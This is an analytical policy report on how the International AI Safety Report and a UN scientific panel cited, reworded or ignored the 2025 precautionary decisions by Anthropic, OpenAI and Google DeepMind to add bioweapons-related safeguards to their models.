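# How regulators and international scientific assessments used AI developers' 2025 findings about dangerous capabilities

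## What the developers determined in 2025, and how its use can be traced

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models, each announced for the first time that one of its models might give serious help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. All three had published policies that called for stronger safeguards in such a case, and they put safeguards in place. None claimed to have proof that its model could give such help.

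Official bodies were writing about the same danger during this period. An international group of scientists published the International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and has updated it since. The European Union issued a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California passed SB 53, and New York passed the RAISE Act. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI, which reported in 2026.

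These texts could take two things from the companies. One is the finding that a particular model, tested in a particular month, might have become dangerous. The other is the format in which companies make such findings, a published policy with thresholds, tests and safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes company policies of this sort as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. That claim is about the format, and it leaves open whether lawmakers and scientific panels used what the companies found when they applied their policies.

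### Threshold, determination and safeguards

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what level of capability leads it to act, and what safeguards then apply. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework.

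Such a framework sets capability thresholds, which are rules describing, before a given model is tested, the level of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards are due. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the wording of the threshold that mattered in 2025, called CBRN-3 after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using such weapons. A capability determination is a finding made under these rules, in which the developer decides that a particular model has reached a threshold, has not reached it, or will be treated as if it had.

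The determination leads to a set of safeguards, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for this threshold. Separate language models check users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Vetted customers who need the blocked material for legitimate work are exempt. Anthropic also pays outside researchers to report universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat the protections. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the weights because they are so large.

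The threshold, the determination and the safeguards can change separately. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, but left the capability threshold unchanged. The same company writes the threshold, commissions the tests, makes the determination and designs the safeguards, but a legislature may adopt one of these elements without the others. For example, it can require every developer to have thresholds without judging whether any model has reached one.

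In its announcement of the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic explained that its policy applies the stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. A decision made for the second reason is a precautionary determination. The developer has not found that its model reached the threshold, but it either could not rule this out or chose not to wait for an answer. Every determination described below is precautionary.

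### Four decisions made under uncertainty

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed under ASL-2 safeguards. The company had made part of this decision before the test results came in. After launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary, partly to have them working before it needed them.

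Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical document published with the two models, distinguishes two kinds of test. A rule-out test sets a target that any dangerous model should meet, so a model that misses it is safely below the threshold. A rule-in test is harder and is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Meeting the target on one of these removes a reason to be confident that a model is below the threshold but does not establish that it is dangerous, and the company worded its conclusion accordingly.

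The test closest to the threshold was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff of the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and the average scores were 25% for the internet group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4. The uplift, meaning each Claude group's score divided by the internet group's, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the acceptable limit, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But because the groups were small and the internet and Opus 4 scores each had a margin of 13 percentage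 points, Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out unacceptable risk.

Other results were mixed. On two long tasks that required the model to work through the steps of obtaining a virus, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.720. Scores below 50% were meant to rule the capability out, and scores above 80% to rule it in. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, far short of Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, though the company thought the human grading of this test was unreliable. Sonnet 4 also beat experts on 17 of the questions, and its scores on the virus tasks, 0.55 and 0.635, were also above the 50% line. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, after weighing these scores together with the smaller uplift and the judgement of Deloitte's specialists. The specialists spent three days trying to get dangerous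 help from the models and found substantially increased risk only with Opus 4, and only in certain parts of the process.

Anthropic said it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" for Opus 4, though it did rule out the next level, ASL-4. It called the deployment precautionary and provisional, and said it might withdraw the protections if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. The evidence was narrower than the label CBRN suggests. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own, and it does not publish the results of the nuclear and radiological tests that a US government agency runs on its models.

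Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". On 17 July 2025, the company launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out multi-step tasks, and decided to treat it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent met this definition. The company reasoned that earlier models had already been close to High, and that a series of small improvements can bring a model to that level even if no single one looks important.

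SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, found that the agent correctly answered 4 of 10 questions from World-Class Biology, a very hard set written by experienced biologists. OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked these ten because they require searching the literature and o3 usually gets them wrong, so the gap is better evidence of what web research adds than of general biological skill. The agent also failed on hard virology questions that o3 fails. It did better than OpenAI's other models in a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, but scored below the 42% median for scientists with doctorates.

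OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They expected the largest benefit for graduate students and for researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience, while inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement. Errors in the agent's answers could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The High level concerns novices, so these views are evidence against a finding that the agent had reached it, although the experts did see a real threat from a resourceful and persistent novice.

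Three weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and also treated its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High. This time, according to the biology section of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the reason was mainly "organizational readiness", because the model was still on the cusp and future updates might be more capable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical laboratory problems, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4%, against 22.6% for human experts and 42.0% for o3. On a companion test about dangerous human pathogens, it scored 53.7%, against 58.3% for o3. SecureBio judged the two models broadly similar overall. OpenAI had not classed o3 as High, so the GPT-5 designation reflected a change in the company's practice and was not a sign that GPT-5 was more dangerous than its predecessor.

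Google DeepMind uses two kinds of threshold where the other developers use one. Below each Critical Capability Level (CCL), it sets an alert threshold meant to give early warning. The relevant CCL, CBRN Uplift Level 1, describes a model that can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and thereby substantially raise that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, reported that the model had reached the alert threshold and that further study was needed to determine whether it had also reached the CCL. Because the company could not rule that out, it launched the model with extra protections, including filters, monitoring of use and the disabling of abusive accounts. An internal council reviewed a written argument that these protections were adequate.

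Google DeepMind published less evidence for this decision than Anthropic or OpenAI did for theirs. It had eight internal and seven external experts test the model on selected attack scenarios and estimate how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with its help, and how much time the attacker would save. The experts thought the model helped substantially more than web search in some parts of the process. This exercise and the model's general capabilities were the main grounds for the alert, but the card contains no figures from the exercise. Deep Think also beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice benchmark in biology and chemistry, though Google DeepMind published these results only as a chart. On open-ended questions, the model did not help consistently or completely with all the most difficult steps.

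Google's first alert, which came before its biological warning, concerned cyberattacks. By June 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model in the same family, had passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the level at which a model cuts the cost of a high-impact cyberattack to a tenth or less. Google judged that the model had not reached the level itself, but responded with mitigations and more frequent testing. Deep Think met the same cyber alert threshold in August.

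### Why the three levels do not measure the same thing

None of the three companies found that its model had crossed a bioweapons threshold, and there is no single threshold that applies to all three.

| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | People with basic training in science or engineering | A novice | An actor with few resources |
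| What the help leads to | Obtaining, making or using a CBRN weapon | Severe biological harm | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties |
| Point of comparison | Tools available in 2023 | None in the wording above | No use of generative AI |
| What the company reported in 2025 | It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the level | It would treat two models as High without definitive evidence | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold; the level itself was undecided |

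The differences are substantive. A low-resourced actor may be a trained virologist, and a novice may be rich. Chatbots were already on the market in 2023, so a comparison with that year's tools measures how much newer models add, whereas Google DeepMind compares its models with a scenario in which the attacker uses no such system. The harms also differ, since a person could obtain a chemical weapon and still be far from able to cause mass casualties with it.

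All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but this did not put their findings on a common scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 card compared the results with those of human experts. Google DeepMind used an earlier multiple-choice form. Anthropic had set its cutoff at the average expert score, 22.1%, but even Claude Sonnet 3.7 exceeded it, and Anthropic treated the test as no longer informative. Sonnet 3.7 remained under ASL-2 throughout, while another company added safeguards to a model that also outscored experts on virology questions. This lack of comparability is also relevant to why lawmakers left thresholds to the companies.

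The developers have treated their 2025 determinations differently since then. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and no longer organises it around safety levels. However, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, keeps a threshold close to the old one, now limited to chemical and biological weapons, and a plan to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections that the company had once said it might remove. OpenAI extended the High designation in biology and chemistry to the GPT-5 models that followed. Google DeepMind assesses its leading models one at a time and issued a separate framework report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the Deep Think alert is best read as applying only to that model at that date.

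### Following a determination into an official text

Five grades describe how much an official text uses a company's findings. Different chapters of a long document may receive different grades. The examples in the table are invented.

| Grade of uptake | What the text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cited by name | Names the developer or model and reports the determination | "Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a serious risk." |
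| Referred to without a name | Reports that some developers made such determinations | "In 2025 several developers added safeguards as a precaution against biological misuse." |
| Criterion mirrored | Sets a test close in content to a developer's threshold, without mentioning any determination | "A model presents a severe risk if it enables people without training to make a biological weapon." |
| Format adopted | Requires frameworks, thresholds and reports, and leaves the thresholds and determinations to the developer | "A developer shall publish the thresholds it uses and report whether a model has reached them." |
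| No trace | Shows neither the determination nor its criterion | A code on AI in hiring that never touches on weapons |

Only a text in one of the top two rows uses a determination in the full sense. The middle grade is the hardest to interpret. A law that mentions helping untrained people make weapons may take its wording from a company's threshold, or the drafters and the company may both have taken the idea from biosecurity experts. Influence also ran from assessments to developers, as when Anthropic's ASL-3 report of May 2025 cited the International AI Safety Report of that January on how AI lowers some barriers to chemical and biological weapons.

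Two checks help distinguish a text that used a company's determination from one that only says something similar. The first is whether the people who drafted the text could have known of the determination, given the dates. The second is whether the text would read differently if the company had never made the determination. The timeline below gives the dates for the first check.

| Date | Companies | Official texts |
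|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first framework | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its first framework | |
| 29 January 2025 | | First International AI Safety Report |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | |
| By June 2025 | Google reports the cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro | |
| 12 June 2025 | | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
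| 17 June 2025 | | Expert report on frontier AI policy for California |
| 10 July 2025 | | EU Code of Practice |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High | |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind reports the CBRN alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI treats gpt-5-thinking as High | |
| 29 September 2025 | | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| 15 October 2025 | | First update to the International AI Safety Report |
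| 25 November 2025 | | Second update to the International AI Safety Report |
| December 2025 | | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, with amendments to follow |
| 3 February 2026 | | Second International AI Safety Report |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's rewritten framework takes effect | |
| 2026 | | First report of the UN scientific panel |

The dates rule out some connections. The January 2025 report was published before all four determinations, so it could not have drawn on them. New York's legislators voted three weeks after Anthropic's announcement and before OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. The EU Code appeared seven weeks after Claude Opus 4 and one week before ChatGPT agent, so at most one of the four could have influenced it. Even that one may have come too late, because drafters usually settle the substance of a text well before they publish it. California's governor signed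 SB 53 after all four.

Passing the first check shows only that a text could have drawn on the developers' findings, not that it did. A duty to publish a safety framework, written into law in September 2025, came late enough to reflect everything the companies had announced that summer. Its wording would very probably be the same if they had announced nothing, since Anthropic's framework had by then been public for two years. By contrast, nobody could truthfully have written before 22 May 2025 that one of these companies had added safeguards because it could not exclude a biological risk.

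## The International AI Safety Report: determinations cited by name

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments present agreed to support a shared scientific account of what general-purpose AI can do and what harm it might cause. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the work and has final responsibility for it. In January 2025, Bengio (2025) introduced the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, as the work of 96 experts. Two shorter texts, called Key Updates, followed in October and November, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026. The first edition came out before the four determinations of 2025 and the other three texts after them, so comparing them shows how the writers used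 the new material.

### Who stands behind a citation

The writers have full discretion over the content, and an Expert Advisory Panel comments on it. For the first edition, 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated the panel's members. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the Report endorses any particular policy. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it.

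The Report's statements about Claude Opus 4 are there because independent scientists thought the matter worth including. People nominated by some 30 governments could comment on the draft, but the statements do not commit any of those governments to a view about the model. They also place no obligation on Anthropic, since the Report makes no policy recommendations and has no legal force.

The United States may not have taken part in the second edition. An official of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel in January 2025, but the United States is not among the 29 countries named in the 2026 edition. That list may be incomplete, because the word "including" precedes it.

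The companies also had a chance to comment. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues thank Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the industry reviewers. The writers considered such feedback and used it where they thought it appropriate. This makes it less likely that they badly misreported a company's decision, but it doesn't show whether the decision was right.

### A company's rating in the January 2025 edition

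The Report cited a developer's risk rating before any of the 2025 determinations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium". The Report mentions this change in the key findings and the executive summary, attributing it both times to an unnamed AI company. It names OpenAI and o1 in the section on biological and chemical attacks.

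That section also gives the test results behind the rating. Evaluators preferred o1's plans for producing biological weapons to plans by experts with doctorates 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions 80% of the time, compared with 55% for the older GPT-4. The model found 73% of the errors in laboratory plans, up from 57%, but it left out important safety details, such as when an experiment would produce something explosive. OpenAI concluded from results like these that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

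Bengio and the other writers added their own caveat that OpenAI had not assessed how useful the model would be to novices. A novice with a good plan might still be unable to carry it out. This objection was substantial because OpenAI's High level concerns help for novices. o1's rating did not trigger the safeguards for that level, which OpenAI first activated in the summer of 2025.

In the same section, the International AI Safety Report warns that fast progress on tests of dangerous knowledge makes it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". Less than four months after the report was published, Anthropic gave almost the same reason for applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. Writing had ended on 5 December 2024, so the warning cannot have come from that decision, and it described a problem with the tests that the companies were about to encounter.

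### Named in the body, unnamed in the summary

The First Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. One of its five opening highlights reports, without naming any company, that several leading developers had released their most advanced models with extra safeguards against the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. The section on risks names all three companies and all four models, and explains each company's reasons separately.

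On the scale used here, the highlights mention the determinations without naming them, while the body cites them by name. The highlights call the safeguards precautionary, but only the body makes clear that Anthropic and OpenAI lacked firm evidence that their models had reached the thresholds. A minister who read only the highlights could reasonably have thought that the companies had found such evidence.

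The Second Key Update, dated 25 November, is about safeguards and risk management. In its introduction, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write that work on these subjects has taken on "new significance", and they give the determinations as the example. They refer to three leading developers, which a footnote identifies as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The passage does not name the models, though three of the four appear in the titles of the company documents it cites. The writers cite their own October update for the companies' inability to rule out misuse, and the companies' documents for the safeguards.

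In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues mention the determinations in the list of key developments, the executive summary, the introduction, the section on biological and chemical risks and the section on risk management. In all these passages, they refer to several developers or companies without naming them. They name the companies in Box 2.2, a half-page panel on developers' risk assessments with one paragraph for each company. In the section around the box, they cite five company documents, including one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model that the box does not discuss.

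The October highlight, the November example and Box 2.2 pass both checks for use of a determination. All three appeared after the last of the four decisions, and they would have had no content without those decisions.

### How the wording changed

The writers retold each decision at least twice. The table sets the fullest versions beside the companies' own accounts.

| | The company's account | October 2025 update | Box 2.2, February 2026 |
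|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3 | Anthropic could not determine that the model had crossed the thresholds, or rule out that further testing would show this | Testing had found no definitive evidence, but Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that they met the High definition and treated them as High as a precaution | OpenAI could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons, and lacked definitive evidence that they would | OpenAI took a "precautionary approach" given a lack of "definitive evidence" |
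| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | The model had reached the alert threshold, on the strength of its knowledge of some scenarios and stages; the CCL was undecided | The model's technical knowledge was enough to count as an early warning sign | It was Google DeepMind's first model to trigger an early warning alert for chemical and biological risk |

Both retellings of Anthropic's decision present the company as unsure what further tests might find, whereas Anthropic was unsure what the model could already do. The October version also changes the wording. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, meaning that its work was unfinished. In October this became "unable to determine", which suggests that the company had tried and failed.

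The October update attributes Anthropic's ASL-3 protections to the model's improved capabilities. Anthropic also wanted the protections working before any of its models needed them. Neither version mentions this motive, so the decision looks more like a reaction to test results than it was.

The October update's wording on OpenAI is stronger than the company's own. OpenAI had cited its models' gradual approach to the High level and, for GPT-5, its own readiness. Neither is a failed attempt to rule out danger, which was Anthropic's reason, but the update attributes that reason to both companies. Box 2.2 corrects this by quoting OpenAI's phrases, but its paragraph on Anthropic uses one of them, "definitive evidence", without quotation marks.

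Box 2.2's account of OpenAI has two further weaknesses. It gives the general definition of the High level from the company's framework, the power to "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", but omits the definition that applied here, meaningful help to a novice in causing severe biological harm. It also does not specify what the evidence would have shown. OpenAI meant evidence that the model was dangerous, but a reader could take it to mean evidence that the model was safe.

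The October update and Box 2.2 omit two qualifications that Google DeepMind attached to its alert. The company based the alert on the model's knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" and recorded that more evaluation was needed to decide whether the model had reached the CCL. Box 2.2 also calls the event a CCL early warning alert without explaining that the alert threshold lies below the CCL, so a newcomer could easily think the model had reached the CCL itself.

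The subject of the alert also narrowed, from all CBRN weapons to chemical and biological ones. This matches the title of the section containing the box, but not the testing. Google DeepMind's own open-ended questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear topics, while the company relied on multiple-choice questions and outside testers for chemistry.

Bengio and colleagues lost the most detail when they described all three decisions in one sentence. They wrote in November that the developers' internal testing could not rule out misuse of the models to help create biological weapons. Calling the testing "internal" leaves out Deloitte, SecureBio and the external experts who worked with Google DeepMind. The sentence also omits who would receive the help and how much they would get, which are the main elements of the thresholds. Almost any model that knows some biology could give somebody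 a little help, so being unable to rule out help of any kind is a much weaker finding than the ones the companies had reported.

The same passage lists enhanced security among the stronger protections that the developers had adopted. This is doubtful for Google DeepMind, which says its security already met the level that its framework requires for this CCL (SL2 on a scale that the research organisation RAND devised for protecting model weights). The protections it added for Deep Think were against misuse by people with access to the model.

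The February 2026 summaries again identify who might be helped, referring to models that might assist novices. That term fits OpenAI's definition, but the other two companies' thresholds describe different people. Using "novices" for all three makes it seem that the companies applied the same test.

The most accurate short summary of the developers' decisions is in the section on risk management, where Bengio and colleagues report that some new models had triggered early warning alerts and that, in other cases, developers could not rule out that further evaluation would show a threshold had been crossed. This distinguishes Google DeepMind's decision from Anthropic's, though neither description fits OpenAI's well.

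None of the retellings presents a precaution as a finding that a model was dangerous. But they make the three decisions look more alike, and more closely tied to test results, than they were. The second effect matters more for policymakers, because it suggests that the safeguards were based only on measurements, when they were also based on planning and caution.

Box 2.2 gives no test scores. It does not mention that the uplift in Anthropic's trial was below the company's own limit for acceptable risk, that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, or that SecureBio judged OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had not classed as High. These facts would have shown readers that which models got the stronger safeguards was partly a matter of judgement.

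The October update's section on cyberattacks also omits that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold for cyber uplift, although the Google model card that the update cites for Deep Think records it. The update treated the biological alert as news, and the cyber alert was an earlier decision of the same kind.

### How much of the evidence comes from the companies

The Report marks industry references with an asterisk, which means that an AI company published the work or, for a preprint, that at least half of its authors work for profit-making AI companies. All five documents that Bengio and colleagues cite for the determinations have one. The asterisk does not indicate whether anyone outside the company has checked the claims.

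The most striking result in the biology section, which has no asterisk, is that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts in a study of troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols (working out why an experiment has gone wrong). According to the October update, the questions drew on knowledge that virologists consider rare. This matters because a lack of practical know-how has long been a barrier for people who have only read about laboratory work. But the result does not directly support the determinations, because OpenAI did not treat o3 as High. A model could therefore achieve this result without its developer concluding that it had reached the threshold. Correcting a protocol on paper also does not demonstrate the ability to carry it out.

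Uplift studies measure the risk more directly because they compare what people achieve with and without a model. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence from these studies mixed. They report one recent study in which AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, and most of these results were not statistically significant. Bengio and colleagues note that the earlier studies were small, that their participants may not have been representative, and that they soon went out of date as models improved.

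Anthropic ran the recent study, which is the trial in which Deloitte graded participants' plans. The Report uses the same reference number for this study and for the Claude Opus 4 determination. Anthropic used the trial's result in making that determination and published both, so the positive study and the determination are not independent evidence, though the Report presents them in different parts of one section.

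The criticisms of the earlier studies also apply to Anthropic's trial. Its groups were small, and although the 2026 edition calls it a real-world study, the participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work. The edition's summary of changes since January 2025 does say that larger studies are needed to confirm the results, but the edition does not give the size of the groups, so readers cannot judge how much larger those studies should be.

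A chart in the same section, based on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, shows leading models approaching or exceeding expert scores on tests related to biological and chemical weapons. Here too, the developers collected and chose to publish most of the public evidence of rising capability.

The International AI Safety Report explains why so little independent evidence exists. A researcher who studied how well AI helps people make weapons could break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and publishing the results could help an attacker. Many researchers therefore use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments often classify what they know. Bengio and colleagues add that developers report their results in varying detail, or withhold them, and that chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones.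 Most tests also examine one tool at a time, while an attacker might combine several. The report concludes that current evaluations could overstate or understate the danger.

Progress on the central gap was slow. In January 2025, Bengio noted that nobody had publicly released a study of how well novices perform laboratory work with a model's instructions. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had helped fund a new study of novice uplift, but the writers did not yet have its results.

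### Conduct or evidence

One could object that the Report gave the companies' claims authority without anyone having checked them. Three companies made these claims about their own products, using thresholds they had written and tests they had commissioned. An international group of scientists then repeated the claims, and the 2026 edition, which names 29 countries near the front, presented them to readers who might distrust a company's press release. The November update is the clearest example, since it cites the October update for what the companies could not rule out, and a reader has to follow two references to find that the companies themselves are the source.

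In the Report's defence, it describes what the companies did. In the key sentences, developers "chose to release" models with additional safeguards, or treated a model as High. A company is the best source on its own decisions, and these statements are true whether or not the models were dangerous. The doubts also appear close to these statements. In October, Bengio and colleagues called the evidence that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons "limited and contested", and noted that many studies had no peer review or independent replication. In 2026 they reported that some experts think novices would still struggle to obtain equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures.

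This defence works for Box 2.2, whose paragraphs describe decisions and have faults only in their details. It works less well for the uplift study, because the International AI Safety Report uses Anthropic's measurement as evidence about what AI can do. Others need to check that claim in a way that they don't need to check a description of the company's conduct.

The defence also does not address the fact that whether a company can rule out a danger depends on the quality of its tests as well as the ability of its model. With several hundred participants in Anthropic's trial, the margin of error would have been much narrower, and the company might have been able to rule out or confirm the danger for the same model. Conversely, a developer that tests carelessly may see no reason for concern and announce nothing. The number of precautionary determinations is therefore a poor measure of how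 many dangerous models exist. The Report's summaries contain little else about the decisions, so readers cannot allow for differences in testing.

In the Report's list of key developments for 2026, Bengio and colleagues make the modest claim that scientific advances in AI have heightened concerns about biological weapons, and they follow it with the companies' precautions. The precautions are excellent evidence that the companies were concerned, since they accepted costs and restrictions as a result, but much weaker evidence that the concern is justified.

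### The frameworks: a count of 12 and their limits

The Report discusses the structure of the companies' policies separately from the determinations, and did so before the determinations were made. In January 2025, Bengio described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose measures that prove useless, but waiting for proof may leave them unprepared. The first edition suggests that risk management frameworks could ease this problem, because some of them call for particular safeguards when new evidence of risk appears. This argument depends on how the policies are structured, so it would hold even if no company had yet applied one to a dangerous model.

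In November, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, more than twice as many as at the start of 2025. They list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The 2026 edition reports that 12 companies published or updated frameworks during 2025, which is a count of companies that worked on a framework that year rather than of all those that had one. Neither figure shows how many companies had applied a framework to a model and reported the result.

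The 2026 edition compares the 12 frameworks in a long table, which shows how much they differ despite their common name. Meta's policy forbids releasing a model at its High level and stops development at its Critical level. Nvidia scores models from 1 to 5 and requires an independent committee to approve any model with the top score. xAI and Magic base their thresholds on capability test scores. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harm in the setting where customers use the model. The count of 12 is a fair measure of how far the format had spread, but it indicates little about how much protection the frameworks give.

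The table also shows why a framework and a determination need separate dates. It describes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, but the company assessed Deep Think under the February 2025 version. A reader who used the table to interpret the alert in Box 2.2 would be relying on rules the company wrote after the assessment.

Bengio and colleagues mainly criticize what the thresholds measure. A capability threshold covers only what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold would state how much expected harm is acceptable, given how many people might try to cause it and how often they would succeed. The writers found that companies often leave their risk thresholds implicit. The frameworks do not tie a level of capability to a measured amount of harm, so readers have to infer what a company regards as too dangerous from what it does, such as restricting access or delaying a release. In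 2026 the writers contrasted this with aviation and nuclear power, where explicit numerical limits on risk are normal.

The 2025 determinations illustrate the criticism, although the writers do not apply it to them. Anthropic's uplift limit of 2.8 is a ratio between the average grades of two sets of written plans, though it looks like a numerical risk threshold because the company linked it to acceptable risk. Converting it into a probability of an attack would require estimates of how many people want to make such a weapon and how many of them would succeed only with a better plan.

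The same decisions also fit poorly with the Report's account of frameworks, which Bengio and colleagues describe as collections of "if-then commitments". In their example, if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with CBRN weapons, the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. In 2025 the developers added safeguards without having established that their models met the condition, a step Anthropic's policy expressly provides for. An official text that copied only the if-then formula would leave a developer free to do nothing while it was unclear whether a model met the condition, and it was unclear in all four cases.

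None of the three forewords to the 2026 edition mentions the determinations, but the one by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, cites dangerous capability thresholds and if-then commitments as practical ways to reduce severe failures. India hosted the summit where the writers presented the Report that month.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, which is one of ASL-3's two purposes. In the 2026 edition, they write that outside assessments are scarce because the frameworks are new, public information is lacking and there are no standard external audits. They add that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision,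 before a release, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

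## Later assessments: the UN scientific panel and governments' own tests

In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa lead the Panel. It released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All four determinations of 2025 were at least ten months old by then, and the Panel could have drawn on any of them.

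### The UN panel: company thresholds without company decisions

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) comes closest to addressing the determinations in a passage in its opening chapter on why the world needs independent assessment. It writes that leading developers have "begun restricting deployment of models that exceed internally defined risk thresholds". It adds that the developers define these thresholds themselves, "without standardized evaluation or external verification".

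The notes to the first of these statements cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and two documents on Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All four set out policies, and none is a system card or announcement in which a company applied its policy to a model. The notes to the second statement cite two Anthropic publications from April 2026, one about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software, and the other about Project Glasswing, a programme for using such models in defence.

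Those two publications suggest that the Panel was describing events other than the 2025 decisions. Its wording fits those decisions badly, since no company had found that its model exceeded a bioweapons threshold, and all three released their models with added safeguards. "Restricting deployment" better describes Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, which it gave only to a limited group of organisations.

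On the scale used here, the Panel refers to determinations in general without naming any. The four determinations of 2025 get the grade "no trace" because the passage could read the same if none of them had happened.

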